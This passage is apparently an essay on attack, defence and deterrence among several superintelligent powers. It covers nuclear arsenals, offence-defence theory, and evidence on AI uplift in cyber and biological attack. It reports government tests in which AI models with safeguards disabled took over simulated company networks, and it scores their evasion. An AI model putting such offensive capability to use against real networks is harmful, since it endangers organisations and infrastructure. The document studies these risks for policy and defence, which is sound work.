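# Attack, defence and deterrence in a world of several superintelligent powers

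## What stability means in a world of several superintelligent powers

Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Accounts of the world after its arrival disagree about how many powers would remain. In some, one state, company or AI system pulls so far ahead that it can dictate to everyone else. Others describe a multipolar world, in which several powers coexist, often peacefully, and none is strong enough to rule the rest. That peace would last only if no power expected to gain by attacking another. Greater intelligence on all sides does not settle whether this condition would hold, because smarter powers may find better reasons not to fight or better ways to win.

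A multipolar world would end if one actor gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate all others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military lead that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise those weapons. Only the strategic monopoly is clearly a decisive strategic advantage, because a state with subnuclear dominance still faces opponents who can destroy its cities. Much of the argument about multipolar peace depends on how far that threat would restrain it.

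### Denial, punishment and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, that it works by convincing the adversary either that its aims are too costly or uncertain, which strategists call deterrence by denial, or that the penalties outweigh the benefits, which they call deterrence by punishment. A well-defended computer network or a dense air defence might deter by denial, because an attack would be unlikely to succeed. Punishment can deter even an attack that would succeed. Unlike denial, though, it depends on the attacker believing that the victim would retaliate even though doing so would recover nothing.

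A little arithmetic shows where each mechanism bites. Suppose a government thinks that an attack would succeed with probability p, values success at G, and expects the fighting to cost C. It expects devastating retaliation with probability r, at a cost of D. Holding back would leave it with W, which is zero if life goes on as before. Attack then pays when

pG − C − rD > W

Denial lowers p and raises C, while punishment raises r and D. Take some invented numbers: p = 0.9, G = 10, C = 1, D = 1,000 and W = 0. The attack pays only if r is below 0.8 percent, so the attacker would need more than 99 percent confidence that no devastating reply was coming. A threat of nuclear retaliation can therefore deter even when the attacker rather doubts it. (Real leaders hold no such numbers, and nothing guarantees that they treat a one percent chance of ruin as one hundredth of ruin.)

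Nuclear punishment depends on the second strike, which is retaliation by nuclear forces that have survived an attack. An attacker can target cities, or it can target the enemy's weapons and command systems, which is called counterforce. Only counterforce lowers r, because destroying cities leaves the enemy's submarines intact and gives their crews a strong reason to fire. A counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate seriously is called a disarming strike or, in an older phrase, a splendid first strike. Two powers are in mutual assured destruction when each can destroy the other even after being struck first. This condition need not be anyone's policy, and it can persist even when governments detest it and spend heavily to escape it.

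A second strike need not be large. Britain has about 225 warheads, but its retaliation depends on the one submarine at sea at any given time, which carries about 40, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

A secure second strike also has limited benefits. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Lalwani's co-author, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons turn contests between states from a balance of power into a "balance of nerves", in which the side that cares more and will run more risk tends to prevail. He said the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can push Russia only so far on matters that Russia considers vital. Short of that limit, pressure and even war remain possible. Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that a country well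 ahead in AI still could not completely dominate a nuclear-armed rival while deterrence holds. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff in AI could change this.

### Three things people mean by stability

First-strike stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even if it expects war. A government that expects war no longer compares an attack with continued peace, so W falls. With the same invented numbers, if the government believes that waiting carries an even chance of the 1,000-point loss, W is −500 and attacking is the better choice whenever r is below about 51 percent. A threat that was more than enough in peacetime is therefore far too weak in a crisis, unless retaliation would be nearly certain whoever struck first. In that case striking first would avoid almost none of the loss, so neither side would have a reason to hurry.

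Arms-race stability is the condition in which neither side can gain an advantage by building more weapons, so neither feels pressure to do so. A pair of states can have arms-race stability without crisis stability, or the reverse. Suppose two countries keep to a treaty limit of ten nuclear bombers each, and each parks all its bombers on a single airfield. They are not in an arms race, but in a crisis whichever struck first could destroy the other's entire force. Two countries with undetectable submarines, by contrast, could compete to build more weapons for decades without making a first strike any more tempting.

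The absence of war is a weaker condition than either. Peace can last because the balance of forces leaves neither side anything to gain by attacking, because no serious dispute arises, or through luck. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, though the balance of forces at the time did not rule that out. The same paper describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, beyond any single weapon it might produce. If so, arms-race stability is probably the hardest of the three to secure among superintelligent powers, because a side that falls behind one year may expect to be helpless a few years later.

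### The nuclear forces such a world would inherit

Unless governments disarm first, a world of several superintelligent powers would start with today's nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda estimate that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. The United States and Russia had about 83 percent of the stockpiled weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) gives the same totals, but it isn't an independent check because the same analysts produced both estimates. Most nuclear governments publish almost nothing about their stockpiles.

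The table sets out Kristensen and Korda's estimates for the three largest arsenals.

| January 2026 | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Basing of those missiles | silos | silos and trucks | about 340 in silos, 130 on trucks |
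| Ballistic-missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

Different kinds of launcher survive an attack in different ways. A silo is a hardened shaft in a fixed place that any rival can find on satellite pictures. Its missile can survive if the silo withstands the blast, if there are too many silos to hit, or if the missile is launched before the attack lands. The number of warheads on each missile also affects first-strike stability. If, for example, an attacker uses two warheads per silo, it needs 800 to destroy the 400 warheads in America's 400 silos, whose missiles now carry one each. It needs only 80 to destroy as many as 400 warheads on Russia's 40 Voevoda missiles, which can carry up to ten each. The Russian silos are therefore a more tempting target, which gives Russia more reason to fire early.

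The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to keep the American silos, also argues that without them an enemy might be tempted to destroy the bombers and submarines "while they are in garrison", and so remove a large part of the deterrent with relatively few weapons. It is right that destroying 400 silos would take hundreds of warheads and destroying a handful of bases would not. But an attack on the bases would miss the submarines at sea, which the argument leaves out.

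Those submarines are the part of the force that an attacker most needs to destroy, but they are hard to find because water blocks radar, the ocean is vast, and the boats are quiet. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one boat could carry as many as 200 warheads. Kristensen and Korda's figures point to a lower normal load of 80 to 100 on an American boat with 20 missiles, which is still twice what Britain keeps at sea.

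Mobile launchers are heavy trucks that carry missiles and hide under netting or bridges and in tunnels. Russia and China have them. The United States does not, because, according to Winter-Levy, the public would not accept nuclear weapons on the roads. Commanders can call bombers back, but bombers are vulnerable on the ground. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has 60 left, down from about 67. A state without nuclear weapons thus used cheap drones to reduce the retaliatory force of the country with the world's largest nuclear stockpile.

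The three arsenals differ in readiness as much as in size. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles on alert, able to launch within minutes. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles. This seems to be changing for part of China's arsenal. China has begun near-continuous submarine patrols, possibly with warheads aboard, and the Pentagon says that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields and is building the satellites and radars it would need to launch them on warning of an attack.

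China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States or Russia, but its warhead stockpile is roughly a sixth the size of the American one. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and some American officials read the build-up as a bid for parity. Kristensen and Korda think that deploying a few warheads, together with early warning, would be meant to strengthen China's second strike. If they are right, the build-up weakens one kind of stability by feeding an arms race and strengthens the other by making a first strike against China less attractive.

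The forecasts deserve some suspicion. Kristensen and colleagues find that the Pentagon appears to have extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line, although the Pentagon also reports that production has since slowed. An American intelligence study of 1984 projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s. The current estimate of 620 is also somewhat uncertain, because analysts have to assign up to 160 warheads to silos that China is still filling.

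### The end of the limits

For most of the time since 1972, treaties capped the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 warheads each on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. An American official called the treaty a "bad deal" and rejected the offer, though Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia has indicated it will stay within the limits for now.

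If it did not, they estimate, Russia could raise its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent without building new missiles. Arming its bombers could take hours or days, its submarines months, and its silo- and truck-based missiles several years. Such a reserve makes arms-race stability precarious, because each side must plan for the warheads the other could load as well as those already loaded.

How much the treaties achieved is debatable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits them with allowing enormous cuts. Kristensen and colleagues agree about the size of the fall, from some 70,300 warheads in 1986, but say the vast majority of it happened in the 1990s, long before New START. New START's less visible benefit was the information each side gained from inspections and from the other's declarations of its numbers. Inspections stopped in 2020 and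 never resumed, and Russia's last declaration dates from September 2022. Each government now has to guess more about the other's forces, and military planners tend to assume the worst when they are uncertain.

Talks have moved slowly. Donald Trump wants China in any new treaty, but Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) reported in November that Beijing was still resisting. In December the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that the three countries would discuss reducing nuclear risk, a more modest subject than arms limits.

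### Three questions about the future balance

Advanced AI could change every term in the inequality above, and the case for a stable multipolar world depends on the answers to three questions about those terms.

Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on p, G and C, that is, on whether AI makes it easier to seize territory, cripple a network or spread a disease than to prevent these things, and on whether the gains are worth having. The political scientist Robert Jervis built a theory of war around the relative ease of attack and defence. If defence had a large enough advantage, the powers would hardly need to threaten punishment.

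If attack would otherwise pay, peace depends on r, the rival's ability to retaliate. Lalwani lists three ways to push r towards zero: destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the command networks that would order their use, or build missile defences that stop whatever is left. Analysts dispute whether AI could make any of these reliable. They would have to work almost perfectly, because a single surviving submarine may be enough to make the attack catastrophic for the attacker.

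Deterrence depends on whether the attacker fears retaliation, because D is the loss as the attacker sees it. Cold War strategists could usually assume that a government consisted of people who wanted to stay alive, keep power and have a country left to rule. A leadership that believed its bunkers would hold might assign a much lower D to the same destruction. So might an AI system that made decisions on a state's behalf and did not share the population's stake in survival.

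## How the balance between attack and defence is defined and measured

States often arm out of fear, and their neighbours cannot easily tell fear from ambition. Jervis (1978) built his account of war on this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever the British intended. Two countries that are both content to leave things as they are can therefore frighten each other into an arms race or a war.

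According to Jervis, two variables decide how bad the dilemma gets. The first is the offence-defence balance. He says the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The second is whether observers can tell forces meant for attack from forces meant for defence. This can be hard, because even a fortress can serve an aggressor. Jervis gives the example of Hitler's line of forts, which his foreign minister expected to keep France out of Germany while Germany's influence grew in central Europe.

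### Money and the first blow

Jervis separates two questions within the balance. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The answer largely determines whether an arms race is stable. If fifty cents is enough and one side adds $100 million of weapons, the other restores its safety with $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and the race dies out after about $200 million in total spending. If it takes $1.20 to offset each dollar, the responses grow from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million, and in this arithmetic they keep growing without limit.

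Jervis also asks whether a state with its existing forces does better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack. The answer largely determines first-strike stability. He argues that when striking first is the better option, states expect short wars, so they arm heavily in peacetime, secure allies early, and read ambiguous behaviour as hostile.

Beliefs about the balance can do this damage even when they are false. Before 1914, Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded European leaders that attack had the advantage, and each army thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. Jervis notes that in the same crisis each navy prepared to defend itself, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected a fleet in harbour.

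Combining the balance with the possibility of telling attack from defence gives Jervis four possible worlds. The table adds his nuclear example of each.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking and defending forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Both sides rely on vulnerable weapons aimed at each other, such as land-based missiles with several warheads each. | A security dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe. Both rely on single-warhead missiles so well protected that destroying one takes more than one. |
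| **They look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Both rely on submarines, and the means of hunting submarines work well. | Doubly stable. Both rely on submarines that nobody can find, and nobody takes limited nuclear war seriously. |

Jervis thought that most of history came closest to the top right. He thought the submarine-hunting world at the bottom left was unlikely, but it is the one that matters most if AI learns to find submarines. A state there could still show good faith by not hunting its rival's submarines. Jervis doubted that this restraint would be easy, since a state that knows it would never attack tends to assume that its rivals know it too.

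### Why nuclear weapons count as defensive

Jervis classes nuclear weapons with trenches and fortresses because they discourage attack, even though almost nothing stops a nuclear missile. Attack makes no sense when the attacker will be destroyed in turn, and he finds that this produces the same results as a strong defence. Security is cheap. When he wrote, the United States spent less than one percent of its national income on deterring a direct attack. Both sides can have the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, and either can keep it by spending much less than its rival spends on trying to take it away. Neither gains by firing first in a crisis.

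A system that protects cities from missiles would usually be called defensive. This classification counts it as offensive, because it lets a state attack without endangering its own population. Accurate warheads also count as offensive, because they threaten the other side's silos. In a multipolar world, an AI-built missile shield could therefore alarm rivals as much as a new bomb, even if its owner wanted only protection.

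When retaliation is assured, nuclear weapons favour the side that already holds what is in dispute, because a threat of nuclear destruction is more believable from a state defending its own country than from one trying to take another's. Jervis writes that the 1950s, when both sides relied on weapons vulnerable to a first strike, would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how much they could gain by striking first.

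### Putting a number on it

The standard attempt to measure the balance is Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998). They define it as a ratio, which can be written as

B = (cost of the forces an attacker needs to take the territory) ÷ (cost of the forces the defender has deployed)

B is the amount an attacker would need to spend divided by the amount the defender has spent. If the defender has spent $10 billion and an attacker would need $30 billion, B is 3. A higher B is better for the defender. The cost-exchange ratio mentioned in strategic debates is similar but covers only the next dollar each side spends.

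Even if B is high, an attacker can win by spending more than B times as much as the defender. The American economy, for example, is fifteen times the size of Russia's, so if both countries put the same share of their income into a war, Russia could rely on denial alone only if B were above fifteen. Rapid growth driven by AI could therefore upset a multipolar world without changing the balance between attack and defence, if one power's economy grew much faster than the others'.

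The ratio is also a poorer fit for weapons that take no territory, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. For these, the numerator has to be the cost of causing some chosen amount of harm. The result may then depend on the amount chosen, since stealing a company's files and shutting down a country's power grid are very different tasks.

Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) defines the balance more loosely. It uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is easier than usual, because in his view conquest is almost never easier than defence. Anyone who calls AI-enabled war offence-dominant could mean this or Jervis's stronger claim, and the two have different consequences. According to Lynn-Jones's *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001), the main complaint about Van Evera's version is that it counts technology, doctrine, geography, domestic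 politics and diplomacy together, and treats the balance as another name for how feasible conquest is. The prediction that wars are more likely when conquest is easy then comes close to being true by definition. Lynn-Jones reports that critics have also faulted Glaser and Kaufmann for ignoring how the two sides' forces interact in war and for confusing the balance with power and skill.

His remedy is to allow for separate balances across the world, within a region and between particular pairs of states, rather than look for a single one. This seems right for a multipolar world, because a power might be safe from one rival and open to attack by another. An average over all its rivals would hide the war most likely to happen.

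### Whether weapons decide the balance

In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), Keir Lieber examines railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. The usual expectation is that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Lieber concludes that technology occasionally favours one or the other, but that leaders' beliefs about the technological balance have little effect on whether they go to war. This directly challenges Jervis's reading of 1914.

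Damon Coletta, in a review of Lieber's later book *War and the Engineers*, explains why the labels "offensive" and "defensive" fail. A state can use new battlefield mobility for defence as well as attack, and soldiers can learn to survive new firepower by taking cover. A railway that carries an invading army to the border can also carry the defenders' reinforcements. Coletta objects that Lieber leaves out organisation and doctrine to make technology easier to measure, and assumes that strong armies quickly work out how to use what they have. German officers spent years between the wars reorganising and experimenting, and some armies manage such changes well before others.

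Stephen Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, argues that the balance depends mainly on the strategic and tactical choices armies make, and he reports that his version of the theory outperforms the one based on technology. In his book *Military Power* (2004), he argues that "force employment", meaning how an army uses its forces in battle, matters as much to victory as numbers or equipment. On this view, the same drones could favour the attacker when one army uses them and the defender when another does. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, similarly find that drones help Taiwan's defence only if the island also buys them cheaply, can keep producing them and adapts its doctrine.

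If Biddle is right, forecasts based on the specifications of future weapons will often be wrong, and an AI system that plans campaigns could matter more than one that designs missiles. Superintelligent planners might also narrow the gaps in skill that his theory relies on, if every side had planners of similar quality. Numbers and technology would then count for more than they have in past wars, though nobody has evidence on this yet.

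The historical record modestly supports the theory. Fearon's conference paper *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1995) calls the European evidence "decidedly mixed". Consistent with the theory, peace among the major powers has coincided with nuclear weapons, and states that share a border have fought each other far more often than states that do not. But Fearon adds that an offensive advantage makes war more of a gamble, which can favour peace. Blagden, in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021), still asks whether a meaningful balance exists that affects the likelihood and severity of war.

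A greater offensive advantage may not always be worse for states. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small, cheap force is enough to deter attack. They do worst at intermediate levels of offensive advantage, where they pay for large armies and also fight costly wars. They do somewhat better when the offensive advantage is very large, even though war is likely. However, this result concerns the average welfare of states, and if war is likely and attackers usually win, a world of several powers would probably not last long.

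### How the balance changes with scale

The definitions so far treat the balance as a fixed property of a technology or a situation. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how it changes as both sides invest more. The paper uses contest success functions, which are formulas that turn each side's investment into the attacker's chance of winning. A common one is A ÷ (A + bD), where A and D are the investments in attack and defence and b measures the defender's advantage. Doubling both A and D leaves the result unchanged, so anyone who uses this formula assumes that scale does not matter.

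Garfinkel and Dafoe find that in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, growth in investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. In the invasion model, when defenders can cover only half a border, extra troops on both sides let the invader send more men through the gaps. Once defenders can cover the whole border, the invader has to fight through their line.

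A small invented example shows the mechanism for software. A program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each search for them, and each finds any given flaw with the same probability p. The defender fixes what it finds, so the attacker can use only those flaws that it found and the defender missed. The chance of this for one flaw is p(1 − p), and the expected number of usable flaws is

100 · p · (1 − p)

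| Chance p of finding a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker has found | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | practically certain |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | about 1 | about 63% |
| 0.999 | about 0.1 | about 10% |

As searching improves, the number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses rises to a peak at p = 0.5 and then falls. If AI raises p for both sides, software that starts near the top of the table, where p is low, becomes less safe before it becomes safer. An intruder may need only one flaw, and the last column shows that even when each side finds 99 flaws in 100, the attacker still has a better than even chance of holding one that the defender missed.

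The formula multiplies the two probabilities, so it assumes that the attacker's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the defender finds it. But some flaws are easier than others for both sides to find. Suppose that 90 of the flaws are easy, with p = 0.99, and 10 are hard, with p = 0.5. On average each side finds about 94 percent, and applying the formula to that average gives 5.6 usable flaws. The true figure is 3.4, because the two sides tend to find and miss the same ones. If rivals search with similar AI models, their findings might overlap even more, which would help the defender.

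The error can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose that 10 of the flaws are in an old program that the defender never checks. An attacker who finds 99 percent of all flaws will find almost all of those 10, however good the defender becomes elsewhere. Attackers deliberately look for software that defenders neglect, so this kind of dependence is probably common.

The example also gives both sides the same p. About 10 flaws remain usable if the attacker finds 99 percent and the defender 90, but only about one if the figures are swapped. The example treats a flaw as fixed as soon as the defender finds it, although a repair can take months to reach every computer. Such delays would account for much of the value of a lead in AI, and a later section models them.

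### Two conclusions for a world of several powers

People who think that advanced AI will favour the attacker often conclude that only concentrated power can be stable. They expect AI to make some extremely destructive weapons cheap, perhaps engineered pathogens, and they doubt that anyone could defend against all of them, since an attacker can concentrate on whichever threat the defender has prepared for least. Fear of retaliation might restrain two or three governments, but it works less well as the number of owners grows. If each owner had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of using such a weapon in a given year, the annual risk of at least one use would be 0.3 percent with three owners and about 63 percent with a thousand. On this argument, some central authority has to get the technology first and keep it from everyone else.

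The argument is strong against letting everyone have such weapons but much weaker against a world of three or four powers. Such a world fares fairly well under the same arithmetic, and its powers could agree to deny the weapons to everybody else, as the nuclear states have tried to do. A state that set out to strip its peers of their weapons would also be starting the kind of war that the arrangement is meant to prevent, and it is not obvious that the final authority would be safe to live under.

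Many powers may be able to coexist, even with imperfect defences, if attackers are usually stopped before they profit. An intruder who has to get through a network step by step must avoid detection at every step, because a single mistake can expose the whole operation. This is the reverse of the cybersecurity saying that the attacker must succeed only once while the defender must succeed every time. If each of twenty steps carries a 10 percent chance of discovery, the intruder completes all of them undetected only about 12 percent of the time. Larger operations also tend to involve more people and leave more traces. An attack with chance q of being caught, a gain G if it succeeds and a penalty F if it fails is worth trying only when (1 − q)G is greater than qF. Defenders can, for example, raise q by watching more closely, reduce G by keeping backups, and raise F by agreeing penalties in advance.

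This makes coexistence depend on detection and response as well as on how hard it is to break in, and I think it better explains why most crime and espionage stay within bounds. It assumes that the attacker weighs gains against losses, which a spiteful one may not do. It also assumes that somebody can impose F. A court can impose it on a burglar, but no court has that power over a nuclear-armed state. The state's rivals would have to expel the intruder or interrupt the attack themselves, or threaten punishment that could hurt them too.

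Superintelligence casts the most doubt on the assumption that attacks are visible and slow. A power with a large lead might build weapons underground or in space, where its rivals could not watch, and then use them within hours. Even if an attack requires many risky steps, that does not protect a defender who notices the first step only after the last is complete.

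## Whether AI favours the attacker in cyber, biological and conventional war

AI helps an attacker most when it speeds up the step that was holding the attack back, and the defender can often use the same AI to speed up a step in its defence. These steps differ between cyber, biological and conventional war, and so does the quality of the evidence. Researchers have tested AI on simulated cyberattacks many times and on laboratory biology a few times. For conventional war, the best evidence comes from real battles.

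### Cyber: finding flaws and fixing them

An intruder has to get into a network, reach the important machines, and steal or break something before the defender removes it. The defender has to know what software it runs, repair the flaws, notice intruders and restore whatever they damage. Skilled intruders used to be scarce, but AI now does a growing share of their work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measures this growth by the length of task a model can complete. It gives each model cyber tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and works out the length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, that was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length was doubling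 every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The first rate would multiply the length by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

These estimates are rough. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of the set. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, because recent models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a task length.

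AISI also builds "ranges", simulated company networks that a model must take over from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model became the first to complete it, and that it averaged 22 steps across ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

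AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route to a takeover. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The table includes the run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

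| Range | AISI's report | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
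| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The cost of an attack matters as much as its success rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and $168 and 15.4 hours for its successor. At those prices, a determined attacker could afford to try a thousand such networks.

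The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and the engineers had switched off one of Windows' protections because it worked badly in the simulation. A setup mistake placed the models further inside the network than AISI had intended. Even so, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Help Net Security adds that bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide could improve them.

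*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI security testing firm Irregular, gives a more limited assessment. It reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52 percent for evasion, against 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the score is a fair measure of escaping notice, Astra is much better than Sol at breaking in but hardly any better at hiding. This would support the argument that rival powers can coexist when defenders usually catch intruders partway through an attack, though it is only one firm's test.

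Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, made a similar distinction. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

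A government that leads in these abilities may not lead for long. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models in cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI has since found a narrower gap, but cautioned that open models may not repeat the recent jumps so quickly. Help Net Security reports that Haigh, citing AISI, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months and thinks open models will probably match Astra during 2027. That would narrow the gap between the great powers, but it would also arm criminals and small states against all of them.

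Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

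Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of such projects, and they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code were faster, using another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

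These are a developer's claims about its own product. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts them and objects, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that the company refuses to release details. A few months later Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public records on behalf of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Of 26,153 findings, Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Most of the findings had not reached a maintainer, because people have to check each one first, so the low number of fixes is weak evidence about how well AI can write repairs.

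Garrity also found that other people had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. This is a small sign that different searchers tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender in the previous section's scaling model.

A British government trial shows that defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in code they control. Teams from nine public bodies searched their own published software for a month with several AI models. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in computing charges, about £32 each, and fixed every critical weakness, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. They also reported that finding flaws "isn't the same as fixing" them.

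Repair is now the defender's slow step. Suppose an attacker and a defender find a flaw on the same day, and the repair takes 14 days to reach every machine. If the attacker needs 20 days to build a working attack, it comes too late. If AI cuts those 20 days to one, the attacker has 13 days to use the flaw. Haigh therefore tells organisations to patch within hours. AI probably now favours the attacker where nobody maintains the software, and it may already favour the defender where one well-staffed organisation writes, runs and updates its own. Governments depend on both kinds of system, and the equipment that runs power stations and water supplies tends to be old and hard to update.

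### Biology: a weapon that spreads by itself

To use a disease as a weapon, an attacker must make enough of a harmful agent and release it. The defender must notice the outbreak, slow its spread, and develop, manufacture and distribute vaccines or treatments. AI first makes expertise easier to obtain, because it can explain a method, suggest why an experiment failed and help design something new. It helps much less with getting materials or with manual laboratory skill.

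AISI found that non-experts with access to AI models were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus than those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This does not show that they could carry out the plan.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that stand in for rebuilding a virus. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence, against nearly 7 percent of the other group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with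 a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a useful advantage from AI. It is still evidence against mid-2025 models being able to turn most beginners into virologists within weeks. Later models are stronger, and no public trial has repeated the experiment with them. The trial also did not measure how much AI helps a trained biologist or a state laboratory, which matters more in a contest between great powers.

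The defender's difficulty is time. If an outbreak starts with 100 people and doubles every d days, the number infected after t days is

100 · 2^(t/d)

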